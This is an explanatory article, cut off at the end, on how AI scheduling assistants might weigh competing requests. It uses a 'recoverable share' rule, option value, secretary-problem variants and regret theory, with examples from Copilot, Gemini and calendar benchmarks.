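# Option value and irreversibility in how AI assistants resolve scheduling and resource conflicts

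## What does an assistant decide when two requests want the same slot?

AI assistants for calendars and bookings are programs, mostly built on large language models, that act for a person inside other software. They answer invitations, move meetings, phone businesses for appointments, and reserve rooms or computing time. Most of this is routine because most requests fit into an empty hour. When two requests need the same hour, only one can have it. The harm from turning down the other depends on facts that a calendar entry rarely contains, such as whether that request will come up again.

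Several fields have worked on parts of this problem, mostly in settings other than calendar scheduling. Economists studied when to delay an irreversible development. Airlines had to work out when to refuse a cheap booking because a more expensive one might follow. AI safety researchers tried to design agents that preserve options their users may want later.

### Thursday at 14:00

In the simplest case, a user has a weekly one-to-one meeting at 14:00 on Thursday, worth 6 to the user. A visiting specialist is giving a single talk at the same time, worth 4. The user cannot attend both.

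The numbers are on a scale specific to this user and have no unit. The 6 is the value of this Thursday's meeting alone, not the whole weekly series. A real assistant would have to estimate both numbers, since invitations don't include them.

A *slot* is a unit of time or another resource that only one of the competing requests can use. A *conflict* arises when two or more requests need the same slot. Some apparent conflicts disappear once someone checks how long things take. For example, if the user could hear half the talk and still have a useful half-hour of the one-to-one, there would be two slots and no conflict. The *forgone option* is the request that loses the slot because the assistant chose another.

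The *opportunity cost* of a choice is the value of the best other use of the slot. It is 4 if the hour goes to the one-to-one and 6 if it goes to the talk. A third request worth 3, such as a haircut, would change neither figure, because the user could have done only one of the other things with the hour.

The assistant would choose the one-to-one based on these figures alone. But the talk won't be repeated, while there will be another one-to-one next Thursday. The example leaves open whether the assistant should consider that a declined request can come up again.

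### The moves open to the assistant

An assistant can *accept* a request, which commits the slot and usually notifies the organiser. It can *decline*, which also sends a message. That message may matter more than the calendar entry, because an organiser who reads a refusal may invite somebody else. The assistant can also *reschedule* one of the two requests if a later slot exists and the other people can make it. In the example, only the one-to-one can realistically move, because the specialist's talk has an audience and a room.

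The remaining options delay the decision. A *tentative hold* reserves the slot without promising it to anyone, so the assistant can still grant either request until somebody needs an answer. The assistant can also *ask* the user, but this takes the user's attention, and a request may lapse before they read the question.

An assistant can combine moves. For example, it might hold the hour for the talk, ask the user on Tuesday, and decline on Wednesday evening if the user hasn't replied. Doing nothing also has consequences, because the talk will start at 14:00 whether or not anyone has answered the invitation.

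### Undoing, recurring, making up

When people call a scheduling choice irreversible, they may mean that the assistant cannot undo its action, that the opportunity will not occur again, or that the user cannot make up the lost value later. These are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but each can be true without the other two.

A user has a seat for a play that runs every night for a month. If the assistant cancels the seat and the theatre resells it within the hour, the assistant cannot get it back, but the play is on again tomorrow and the user will enjoy it just as much then.

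Suppose the assistant declines this week's session of a weekly meeting, and the other attendees give the hour to someone else. The meeting will take place next Thursday as usual, but the group picks a supplier this week and will have signed the contract by then, so the user can no longer influence the choice.

Finally, suppose the user misses a talk by someone who will never visit again, but the organisers recorded it. The user can still get most of what the talk offered by watching the recording, except the chance to ask a question. Watching it also takes an hour on a later day.

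| Case | Can the assistant undo its action? | Will the opportunity occur again? | Can the user make up the value later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled theatre seat, since resold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weekly meeting with an urgent decision | No | Yes | No |
| Missed talk with a recording | No | No | Mostly |

A designer who considers only one column will get some cases wrong. An undo button only partly deals with the first column. Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* describes such a button for calendar changes made through its Gemini assistant, but warns that it cannot recall an email already sent to an event's guests. A rule that recurring meetings always give way deals with the second column, but the user would lose a say in the choice of supplier.

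We can fill in only the second column from the Thursday example as described. We know that the one-to-one will happen again and the talk won't, but we don't yet know how much of either one's value the user could recover after missing it.

### The same problem on a computing cluster

All of this also applies outside calendars. Suppose a research group shares a cluster of linked computers, and two jobs each need all eight of its processors from 20:00 to 08:00. One is a nightly test of the group's software, and the other is an analysis for a paper due at noon the next day. The slot is the eight processors for those twelve hours. Accepting a job means starting it, rescheduling it means putting it back in the queue, and placing a hold means reserving the processors.

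The three questions also apply here. If the assistant starts the wrong job and stops it at midnight, the loss is minutes of work if the job saves its progress and four hours if it doesn't. The test will run again tomorrow and catch most of what tonight's run would have caught, a day later. The analysis is of little use after noon. One difference is that the two jobs may belong to different people, in which case the assistant can't compare them on a single user's scale.

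Meeting rooms have the same structure. *ASPERA* (Coca, Gaynor and colleagues, 2025) simulates a company with a room-booking system and includes 250 tasks for an assistant to carry out there. In one task, the user wants a day's diary rearranged so that the important meetings come first, and the assistant needs some ranking of the meetings before it can start. Given the full documentation, OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, completed about 80% of the tasks, and its contemporary GPT-4o completed 45%. The score measures whether a model can turn a request into correct actions, but not whether it can decide which of two requests should get the room.

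### Some terms from decision theory

Numbers like the 6 and the 4 are usually called *utilities* when they also describe a person's choices under risk. If these numbers are utilities and an empty hour is worth 0, the user would be indifferent between the talk for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the one-to-one and a one-third chance of an empty hour, because two-thirds of 6 is 4.

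That calculation gives an *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the specialist has a one-in-four chance of cancelling and leaving the hour empty, keeping the slot for the talk has an expected value of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.

*Discounting* makes later benefits count for less than immediate ones. The usual method multiplies a benefit by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. With γ = 0.95 per week, a meeting worth 6 counts as 5.7 today if it is a week away and about 3.6 if it is ten weeks away. Over the few weeks that matter in most calendars, impatience alone probably has a small effect. The risk that the later meeting never takes place may well have a larger one, and it should be included in the probabilities.

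A calendar presents a stream of choices, and today's answer alters the choices available tomorrow. The standard model for this is a *sequential decision problem*, whose most common form is the Markov decision process. The *state* is everything relevant at a given moment: the day, the entries in the calendar, the invitations still open. The *action* is one of the moves described above. After each action the state changes, partly by chance, since new invitations arrive that nobody foresaw. The *reward* is the value gained at that step, for instance 6 if the one-to-one takes place. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and its worth is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it leads to:

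V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one period later, and E is the expected value over random outcomes. Comparing 6 with 4 only accounts for r₀. If going to the talk makes next week's one-to-one more useful, or lets a problem get worse in the meantime, that effect appears in r₁ or later rewards. The reward is only the designer's or the assistant's estimate of what the user values, so a policy can score well on it and still serve the user badly.

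### What the assistants of 2026 may do

Current products can make nearly all of these moves. Google's Gemini Spark can reply to invitations and schedule, reschedule and cancel events, according to *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. Google has since renamed Spark as Tasks, and Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced that it was now free in six countries. Tasks can also phone businesses that offer no online booking, though businesses can refuse such calls. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*, reports that when Josh Woodward, a vice president at Google Labs, asked it to book a service for a minivan, it phoned two dealerships and found a time that fitted his calendar. OpenAI's ChatGPT can schedule and update events in Apple's iCloud calendar, according to AppleInsider's *ChatGPT can now manage your iCloud Calendar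 and iCloud emails* (2026).

The products differ more in when the user has to approve. Google mostly asks for approval of each action. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* lists scheduling an event as a step that needs confirmation, and Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini* says that on phones the assistant prepares a reservation and the user taps to finalise it. With Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Outlook calendar, the user approves a rule once, such as accepting every meeting from a manager when the calendar is free, and Copilot then applies it to each invitation. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that users must switch this on and that a history view explains each action. Such a rule is a policy in the technical sense, or part of one, that the user writes in ordinary English.

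Standing rules save more effort, but their mistakes are harder to notice. In *How to get Copilot to stop automatically accepting your manager's meetings?*, Koskela (2026) describes turning on automatic acceptance from a pop-up, after which Copilot accepted a manager's meetings before Koskela could object. The manager was booking open slots, so the software had no conflict to detect. But a meeting in an open hour still displaces any other use the calendar's owner had in mind for it.

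Per-action approval has its own weakness, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Sadly Unfulfilled Promise of the Outlook Calendar Agent* illustrates. Its author asked Outlook's agent to enter a cycling plan. The agent asked for a single confirmation and put two rides at the same time on the same Friday, and explicitly telling it not to double-book did not help. These are two people's experiences and give no failure rate, but broader tests suggest that reliability was a general problem in the first half of 2026. In *Claw-Anything* (2026), a set of 200 personal-assistant tasks set among months of simulated emails, calendar entries and other activity, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, since replaced by newer models, got 34.5% right on a single attempt.

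Outlook offers two settings that would resolve the Thursday conflict in opposite ways. Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot* suggests an instruction to decline every meeting that conflicts with an existing one. Because the one-to-one is already in the calendar, Copilot would decline the talk. The other setting, automatic rescheduling, is available for personal appointments and meetings with one other person. The user ticks a box on the event in advance and can mark acceptable days and times. If the user later accepts something else for that hour, Copilot moves the event to the nearest free time within those limits. A user who had ticked the box for the one-to-one and then accepted the talk would hear the specialist at 14:00, and Copilot might move the one-to-one to 16:00.

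Neither setting uses the 6 or the 4. Under the first, the request that reached the calendar first keeps the slot. Under the second, the user has already made the choice by accepting the talk, and Copilot only finds a new time for the displaced event. The tick-box does give some information about recovery, because by ticking it the user indicates that the event can move to another hour without much loss. itelio's *Copilot can now automatically reschedule 1:1 meetings and personal events*, a copy of Microsoft's notice, recommends the option for weekly one-to-ones that need no fixed time.

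Copilot stops moving an event after five automatic moves because, according to Microsoft, such an event is probably not a priority. That inference seems weak, since Copilot may keep moving a meeting only because nothing else that week can move, even if its owner cares about it a good deal.

Reclaim, a calendar service, ties protection more closely to how many other times are still available. It first enters a habit such as lunch or exercise as free time, so that colleagues can still book over it. *How Reclaim uses free and busy time to keep your schedule flexible* explains that the service switches the entry to busy as the other possible times fill up. In an older version of the product, according to *Time Defense settings for Habits*, the switch depends on how much of the habit's permitted window is left, how soon it is due to begin and, by default, the habit's priority.

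## Should it count that a declined request can come back?

If the user misses Thursday's one-to-one, most of its business can wait a week, but a missed talk loses nearly all its value. An assistant that serves the user for longer than one afternoon should account for this difference, and under a few assumptions it can do so with a single multiplication.

### The rule

The *recoverable share*, written ρ (rho), is the fraction of a forgone option's value that the user can still expect to get later. The literature has no standard name for it. The user loses none of the value when ρ is 1 and all of it when ρ is 0. The share already accounts for the delay and for what is given up by using the later slot, which might otherwise go to another request.

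Suppose several requests compete for one slot, and each request j has a value vⱼ and a recoverable share ρⱼ. If the assistant gives the slot to request i, the user gets all of vᵢ now and the recoverable part of the others later:

total(i) = vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ρⱼvⱼ

Adding ρᵢvᵢ to the sum and subtracting it from the first term gives

total(i) = vᵢ(1 − ρᵢ) + Σⱼ ρⱼvⱼ

The second sum now runs over every request, including i, so it is the same whichever request gets the slot, and only the first term depends on the choice. The assistant should therefore choose the request with the largest v(1 − ρ). This is the request's *irrecoverable loss*, the value that would be permanently lost if it did not get the slot.

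Suppose ρ is 0.9 for the one-to-one and 0.1 for the talk.

| Request | Value v | ρ | Irrecoverable loss v(1 − ρ) | Total if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 + 0.4 = 6.4 |
| Talk | 4 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 4 + 5.4 = 9.4 |

The talk wins by 3, even though it is worth less. The assistant doesn't need to know that the one-to-one's ρ is exactly 0.9. With the talk's loss at 3.6, the one-to-one wins only if 6(1 − ρ) exceeds 3.6, which requires a ρ below 0.4. The assistant therefore only needs to know whether the user can make up more than 40% of a missed meeting, and many users could answer that without much thought. If the organisers record the talk and its ρ rises to 0.9, its loss falls to 0.4 and the one-to-one wins.

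When every request has the same ρ, the rule ranks them in order of value. Ordinary priority lists therefore work for conflicts between similar requests, such as two weekly meetings with equally patient colleagues. They go wrong when only one of the requests can wait.

The derivation depends on some assumptions. The values must be additive and on one scale. The assistant must have to decide now, before it can learn more. A request's ρ must not depend on which other request won, as it would if the specialist's talk answered the question that the one-to-one was meant to settle. Finally, the recoveries must not compete for the same later slot, which is probably the first assumption to fail in a busy calendar.

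### Two deferred requests and one free hour

Suppose the only free hours this week are Thursday and Friday at 14:00. A budget review worth 6 and a supplier call worth 5 could each take place on either day, but both are worthless after Friday. A product demonstration worth 4 can happen only on Thursday. Taken one at a time, the review and the call both have a ρ of 1 because Friday is free, so the assistant gives Thursday to the demonstration. But Friday has room for only one of the other two, so the user ends the week with 4 + 6 = 10 instead of the 11 that the review and the call would have given together.

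Computer scientists have studied this problem for network switches, which can send one packet of data per time step. Each packet is worth its full weight until its deadline and nothing afterwards. The method in *A φ-Competitive Algorithm for Scheduling Packets with Deadlines* (Veselý, Chrobak and colleagues, 2018) relies on a *plan*, the most valuable set of waiting packets that can all still meet their deadlines. To compute it, the switch goes through the packets from heaviest to lightest. It adds a packet if, for every future step, the planned packets due by then still fit into the steps available. In the calendar example, the review and the call go in, but the demonstration stays out because three events due by Friday don't fit into two hours.

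An assistant can use the same procedure to get ρ right for several requests at once. It would compare the best plan that includes the demonstration with the best plan that leaves it out, instead of checking separately whether each request has a free hour later.

A plan covers only the requests that have already arrived. To account for unforeseen ones, Veselý and colleagues compare a method's result with the best schedule possible in hindsight. Earlier researchers had proved that a switch that always sends the heaviest packet gets at least half of that schedule's total weight, and that no deterministic method can guarantee more than 1/1.618 of it, about 62%. Veselý and colleagues found a method that reaches this limit.

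A small example shows why always taking the most valuable request does badly. Suppose one request is worth 6 and can wait a week, and another is worth 4 and can't. If the assistant takes the request worth 6 first and nothing else arrives, the user gets 6 out of a possible 10. If it takes the request worth 4 first, the worst likely outcome is that a new request worth 6 arrives next week and can't wait, in which case the user gets 10 out of a possible 12. Deferring the more valuable request is still a risk, but a smaller one in this case. These are worst-case figures, and an assistant with reasonable forecasts of what will arrive should do better on average.

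### When the return is uncertain

A packet stays in the queue until its deadline, but a declined speaker might not come back. The *secretary problem*, a puzzle about when to stop searching, gives some idea of how much even an uncertain return is worth. An employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and succeeds only by hiring the best. The best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% and then take the first candidate who beats all of them. It succeeds about 37% of the time.

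In *The Secretary Returns*, Vardi (2014) lets every candidate appear twice, with all the appearances in random order, which raises the employer's success rate to about 77%. Accepting someone at a first appearance gains nothing, because that person will certainly be back and the employer will have seen more of the field by then. Even without knowing how many candidates there are, an employer can succeed at least two-thirds of the time by taking the best candidate so far at their second appearance, with no waiting period. This is encouraging for calendars, where nobody knows how many requests are coming.

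Agrawal and Saxena (2026), in *Some Variations of the Secretary Problem*, looked at the cases in between, where each candidate returns with probability p. With 100 candidates, they calculated these success rates:

| Chance of return p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hiring the best | 37% | 48% | 60% | 69% | 77% |

More than half of the gain comes from raising p from 0 to 0.25, so on these figures even a modest chance of return is worth knowing about. The middle figures are rough, though. The calculation keeps a candidate's chance of return at p however long they have been away, when a long absence should lower it. The employer also accepts a promising newcomer at random, with probability 1 − p, and Agrawal and Saxena don't show that this is the best policy. The puzzle also doesn't match a calendar exactly, because the employer gets nothing for the second-best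 candidate, while a user usually gets some value from a second-best time slot.

### Recurring is not the same as recoverable

It is tempting to say that the one-to-one has a high ρ because there is another one next Thursday. But next Thursday's meeting would take place anyway. Its own value is part of the user's future whichever request wins this week, so it drops out of the comparison. What counts is how much *more* next week's meeting is worth because this week's didn't happen:

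ρ = (value of the next session after a miss − its value after attendance) / value of the missed session

If next week's meeting is normally worth 6, but worth 11.4 when it also covers this week's business, then the user recovers 5.4 of the 6 lost by missing this week's meeting, so ρ is 0.9.

In the earlier example, a user who misses the weekly meeting where a supplier is chosen can't influence that choice by attending next week. The meetings continue, but ρ is 0 for the supplier decision in the missed session.

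### A meeting that always gives way

The rule fails badly if the assistant applies it carelessly. Suppose a different one-off talk worth 4 comes up every Thursday. If ρ stays fixed at 0.9, the one-to-one scores 0.6 against the talk's 3.6 every week, and the user never meets that colleague again. Each skipped meeting counts as a loss of only 0.6, but three months without meeting harms a working relationship by much more than twelve times that.

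Holding ρ fixed is a mistake because the recoverable share falls with each skipped meeting. After one skip, the next meeting can cover most of the backlog. After two, an hour is no longer enough, and some decisions have gone ahead without the user. Suppose the share falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.2.

| Week in a row with a conflict | ρ of the one-to-one | Its irrecoverable loss | The talk's irrecoverable loss | Who gets the slot |
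|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 | Talk |
| Second | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | Talk |
| Third | 0.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 | One-to-one |

The meeting takes priority in the third week. If holding it clears the backlog and resets ρ to 0.9, the user keeps one in every three meetings for as long as the talks continue.

The week-by-week rule is still slightly too short-sighted, because it doesn't count how holding the meeting lowers the loss from the next skip. Over the three weeks the user loses 0.6 + 2.4 + 3.6 = 6.6, or 2.2 a week. If the user skipped one week and attended the next, the loss would be 0.6 + 3.6 = 4.2 over two weeks, or 2.1 a week. The gap is small with these numbers but widens if ρ falls faster. With ρ at 0.45 in the second week, the losses would be 2.5 and 2.1 a week. A designer could fix this by adding the number of consecutive skips to the state of the sequential decision problem.

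The assistant should estimate ρ from what it will actually do next week. A ρ of 0.9 in the first week only makes sense if the next meeting will take place. If the assistant's own rule will cancel that meeting too, the estimate is wrong from the start.

Starvation of this kind is common wherever someone works through a list by fixed priority. In *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, Barabási modelled a person who always does the most important task on a list, then replaces it with one of random priority. Most tasks get done almost at once, while a few wait for an extremely long time. The probability of a wait of length τ falls only in proportion to 1/τ. These long waits appear even when the list has only two tasks. If the person picks tasks at random instead, long waits become exponentially rare.

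One remedy is to let priority change with time. *Time-Varying Priority Queuing Models for Human Dynamics* (2011) models a task with varying priority that competes with random interruptions, and draws on earlier work in which a task's priority rises as it ages or its deadline approaches. A falling ρ has the same effect on a calendar, because v(1 − ρ) rises each time a request is skipped.

Copilot's cut-off after five automatic moves doesn't account for this effect. The assistant should let go of an event that the user stopped caring about long ago, whose v has fallen, and protect a neglected one whose ρ has fallen, but it can't tell them apart by counting moves.

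### Estimating ρ from a calendar

No calendar has a field for ρ. An assistant can build an estimate from the chance q that a usable second opportunity comes up, the share r of the value that is left when it does, and the share b that a substitute would provide if it doesn't:

ρ = q × r + (1 − q) × b

For the talk, suppose the specialist has a 5% chance of coming back while the topic still matters, a later visit would be worth 80% as much, and a colleague's notes would otherwise give the user 6% of the value. Then ρ is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.06, or about 0.1.

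An event's recurrence rule is the easiest evidence on q to obtain. If a calendar entry repeats every Thursday until 17 December, the assistant can see when the next session is and which session is the last. The tenth class of a ten-week course may have a much lower ρ than the other nine, even if all ten have the same title.

Notice periods mostly affect r. If a clinic books six weeks ahead, a cancelled appointment can be rebooked for about six weeks later, and r is what the appointment will be worth by then. That may be nearly its full value for a routine check-up, but much less for a painful tooth.

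An assistant can roughly calculate the chance of getting a place from a waiting list. Say the user would be twelfth in line for a workshop two weeks away, and about three people drop out each week. The assistant should expect about six places to open. If people drop out independently, the chance that at least twelve do so in time is about 2%.

For events without a schedule, past frequency is a starting point. Suppose a certain kind of event has appeared 3 times in the last 52 weeks. If such events arrive independently and at a constant average rate, which is what statisticians call a Poisson process, the chance of at least one in the next 8 weeks is

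1 − e^(−8 × 3/52) ≈ 0.37

The 37% estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three events. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate corresponds to a chance of anywhere from about 9% to 74%. A year without an occurrence doesn't show that something will never happen, because it is still just compatible, at the same confidence level, with a rate of three a year, and therefore with the same 37% chance.

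The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too. Barabási collects evidence that emails, print jobs, online games and other human activities come in bursts with long gaps between them. If the three events all fell in one busy month last spring, the chance of another in the next eight weeks is probably well below 37%. If they came at regular intervals of about 17 weeks, the chance depends mostly on when the last one was.

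Calendar records can also show how often earlier missed meetings were made up. Kelemen and Miglász (2016), in *50+ Metrics for Calendar Mining*, define measures and give database queries to compute them, such as how often a meeting has moved, how long before its start the invitation went out, and how likely one person is to accept, decline or delegate invitations from another. An assistant could go further and count how many of the last twenty cancelled one-to-ones with a given colleague still took place within a week. If seventeen did, 0.85 is a sensible first guess for q. Kelemen and Miglász offer their measures to help organisations run meetings better, and don't test whether any of them predicts what a user can recover. They also warn, in effect, against reading too much into one number, since frequent rescheduling could come from too many invitees, an overloaded organiser or bad timing.

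Whether an event has a substitute is harder to look up in a database, because it depends on what the event is for. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which a doctoral student has five overlapping events. The correct answer is an eight-minute equipment check, because skipping it could spoil the coming experiments. A daily planning meeting ranks third, partly because a written update could replace it. The weekly reading group and a workshop on writing a CV come last, because moving them does little harm. An assistant that looked only at which of these events repeat would miss most of those reasons.

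Finally, the assistant has to be careful about why a request seems urgent. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu et al., 2018) reports five experiments in which people tended to choose a task with a lower payoff over one with a higher payoff when the first merely seemed about to expire. The rule gives some protection against this because an irrecoverable loss can never be larger than v, so a request worth 0.5 can lose at most 0.5, however soon it expires. The protection fails if the request is worth a good deal and the assistant believes a false claim that something is unique.

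### The doctor's appointment

Language models that take rescheduling into account can still differ on which event is easier to move. Li and colleagues, who built a benchmark of calendar conflicts, report a case in which a doctor's appointment overlaps with an internal meeting about a "SEV2" incident, a technical failure of medium severity. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, ranked the appointment first. Its stated reasons were that medical appointments are time-sensitive, involve more personal risk and are harder to move than many internal meetings. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, ranked the incident meeting first. Its stated reasons were that a standard medical visit is "generally reschedulable" and that the user's absence could slow the response to the incident.

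Li and colleagues count the second answer as wrong. They point to drawbacks of moving the appointment that Qwen3-32B left out: the wait for a new date, the clinician's schedule, cancellation fees and the health risk of a delay. By contrast, the user could send a colleague to the incident meeting, attend part of it, or read the notes and the incident log afterwards.

Changing ρ alone can reverse the decision, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the incident meeting is worth 8 and the appointment 6. If ρ is 0.8 for the appointment and 0.2 for the meeting, declining the appointment loses 1.2 and declining the meeting loses 6.4, so the meeting wins easily. If ρ is 0.3 for the appointment and 0.6 for the meeting, the losses are 4.2 and 3.2, so the appointment wins. In the real case, Qwen3-32B also seems to have put a high value on the meeting itself, since Li and colleagues diagnose a tendency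 to treat any incident as an obligation that overrides everything else.

This is one example with two older models, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. The verdict also depends on details missing from the case. If the user is the only engineer who understands the broken system, and the appointment is a routine check-up at a clinic with free slots on Monday, Qwen3-32B's ranking looks right. But the example does show that a word like "reschedulable" can hide an unchecked estimate. The benchmark's standard prompt already lists "scheduling flexibility" among the factors models should consider, along with urgency, hierarchy and several others. It might help more to ask for the next available date and what the user would lose by waiting until then.

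### Double counting

A user who rates the talk a 4 may already have taken into account that it happens only once. If so, multiplying by 1 − ρ counts the same fact twice.

Whether this happens depends on which question the user answered. The answer to "How useful would it be to attend this?" is v, while the answer to "How bad would it be to miss this?" is something close to v(1 − ρ), because most people will think about whether they could catch up later. Suppose the user answered the second question with 6 for the one-to-one and 4 for the talk. Then the one-to-one should get the slot, and an assistant that applied the rule to those answers would overturn a ranking that was already correct.

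An assistant can also count recoverability twice when it infers priorities from past decisions. A user who often skips the one-to-one to hear visiting speakers has already weighed what would be lost either way. Scores fitted to those choices therefore include recoverability, at least for conflicts like those in the record, and the assistant shouldn't discount them for it again.

So the objection is correct for many of the numbers an assistant will have, which is a reason to keep v and ρ separate from the start. The assistant can check which kind of number it has by asking whether the user's answer would change if the same talk took place again next week. If the 4 drops to 1, it measured the loss from missing the talk, and if it stays at 4, it measured the talk's value and the rule applies.

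### Explicit instructions

Suppose the user has said, "Never move my one-to-one with Dana." Under the rule, the assistant would still send the user to the talk, which would be wrong. The user may know that Dana is thinking of resigning, or may have broken a promise to her last month, and neither fact is in the calendar. Even if the user has no good reason, it is their time. The assistant should use an instruction like this to remove options before it calculates anything, then apply the rule to whatever is left. Li and colleagues make a similar point about the doctor's appointment, noting that users often treat some personal commitments as fixed constraints.

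Broad standing instructions are a harder case. A user who tells Copilot to decline anything that conflicts with an existing meeting was probably thinking of routine invitations, not a specialist who visits once. The assistant should still obey, but if missing the specialist would be a much greater loss than missing the meeting, it has good reason to mention the conflict while the user can still change the instruction.

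### Does a lost option still matter?

At the moment of choice on Thursday morning, neither option is lost yet, and ρ is a forecast about the future. The rule therefore avoids an objection some decision theorists would raise, that forgone options are irrelevant because a rational agent should look only at what it can still do. This view is usually called consequentialism in this debate. The count of skipped meetings is also compatible with it, because past skips matter there only through the backlog that exists now, though the objection has more force against the count because it seems to let the past influence the present.

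An assistant that maximises expected value can therefore forget the options it gave up once it has recorded their lasting effects. This changes if it can't assign probabilities and uses regret instead. The *regret* of a plan in a given state of the world is the best payoff that any plan under consideration would have had in that state, minus the plan's own payoff. *Minimax regret* means choosing the plan whose worst regret is smallest. The result depends on which plans are under consideration, and Halpern and Leung (2015) asked in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* whether these should include plans that the agent has already made impossible.

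Halpern and Leung's main example is procrastination. A student has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. She can study on both days, play on the first and study on the second, or play on both. The payoffs below satisfy their conditions. Each day of play is worth 2. If the exam is hard, studying on both days brings 5, and never studying loses 3.

| Plan | Payoff if hard | Payoff if easy | Worst regret on day 1 | Worst regret on day 2, lost plan ignored | Worst regret on day 2, lost plan included |
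|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 5 | 0 | 4 | lost | lost |
| Play, then study | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Play both days | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

On the first day, playing and then studying has the smallest worst regret, so she plays and intends to study the next day. On the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible. If she drops that plan from the comparison, playing again has a smaller worst regret than studying (1 against 2), and she never studies. If she keeps it in, studying has the smaller worst regret (3 against 4), and she studies as she intended. She has learned nothing new about the exam overnight, so her choice depends only on whether she still compares her options with the plan she gave up.

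Halpern and Leung prove in general that an agent minimising regret never abandons a plan it earlier judged best, provided it keeps every initially available plan in the comparison and learns nothing new. When new information does arrive, the agent must still compare against plans that are no longer available to rule out such reversals, but its beliefs must also meet a further condition. Agents that maximise expected utility avoid reversals without either requirement.

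The student's problem closely resembles that of the one-to-one meeting that loses its slot every week. In both cases, a plan to catch up later justifies today's choice, but the plan is dropped when the time comes. Halpern and Leung also describe the other standard solution, which is to predict one's own later choices and disregard any plan one won't carry out. This solution seems simpler for a calendar assistant that can make rough probability estimates. The assistant would estimate ρ from what it will actually do next Thursday. Keeping a record of lost options is more useful to an assistant that works with worst cases. Halpern and Leung suggest that such an agent might give recently lost options more weight than older ones.

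Regret here is a calculated quantity, and how much regret a user will feel is a poor guide to ρ. Psychologists disagree about whether people most regret what they can still change or what they no longer can. One proposed reconciliation is that irreversible losses hurt more at first and correctable ones hurt more later. In *Past and future regret and missed opportunities*, Papé and Martinez (2017) asked 216 students to imagine buying a mug for €15 that one importer had recently sold at half price, or that another importer would soon sell at half price. The buyer overpaid by €7.50 in every version. Students who heard about only one discount felt more regret over the past one. When they then heard about the other discount, their answers shifted towards the one they heard about second. An assistant that set ρ by predicting regret would rank equal losses differently depending on the order in which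 the user heard about them.

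## When is it worth waiting before committing a slot?

An assistant that has to decide at once should choose the request with the largest irrecoverable loss, but often it can wait. Suppose it learns on Monday that the one-to-one and the talk conflict, and the organisers will announce on Wednesday whether they are recording the talk. A recording would reduce the talk's irrecoverable loss from 3.6 to 0.4, below the one-to-one's 0.6, so the one-to-one should then get the slot.

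If there is a 50% chance that the talk will be recorded, the expected loss from missing it is 2.0 on Monday, and an assistant that decides then picks the talk. An assistant that waits picks the talk if there is no recording and the one-to-one if there is, which avoids an average loss of 0.5 × 3.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.1. Waiting is therefore worth only 0.1. News of a recording would change the choice, but the loss from picking the talk by mistake is just 0.2, and keeping two sets of people waiting until Wednesday could easily be worse.

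The 0.1 is an *option value*, the extra value of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before choosing. Economists first developed the concept for decisions about land.

### Developing a valley

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the original model in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, worked out how it relates to the value of information. In Arrow and Fisher's model, a planner can permanently develop a wild valley now, or leave it alone and decide again in a second period. The planner knows what each choice would bring in the first period but not in the second, perhaps because a plant in the valley might turn out to have a medical use. The planner finds out before the second period begins, whether or not anyone has developed the valley.

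Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the model in its simplest form. Let B₁(0) be the first-period benefit of leaving the valley alone and B₁(1) the benefit of developing it. B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ) are the same for the second period, where θ (theta) stands for the unknown facts. The planner can do one of three things:

- Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
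- Wait, learn θ, then choose: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]
- Wait, but choose from today's averages: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The option value is the second line minus the third:

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The gain from learning θ before choosing is never negative. A planner who learns θ could ignore it and pick the use with the better average, which would do exactly as well as choosing without the information. Switching only when the other use turns out better can only add to that. (This is Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum, a convex function.) The gain is zero if the same use is best whatever θ turns out to be.

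Arrow and Fisher called this *quasi-option value* because economists already used "option value" for something else. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains that the older concept concerns people who dislike risk. Someone who might visit a park may be willing to pay a fixed sum now to guarantee access. The older option value is the most they would pay minus the average benefit they expect from visiting. It involves no learning and can be positive or negative. Arrow and Fisher's version exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk, and it is the only one used here.

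*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) calculates option value for a partly hypothetical case, the land where a wild perennial relative of corn grows in the Mexican mountains. The plant might help breeders. On the paper's assumptions, developing the land would bring future benefits of $3.1 billion on average and preserving it only $0.8 billion, but the option value is still $0.33 billion. A planner should therefore develop immediately only if the benefits of development today exceed those of preservation by at least $0.33 billion, while a planner who worked from averages would develop for any positive difference.

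### A trade fair and an undecided client

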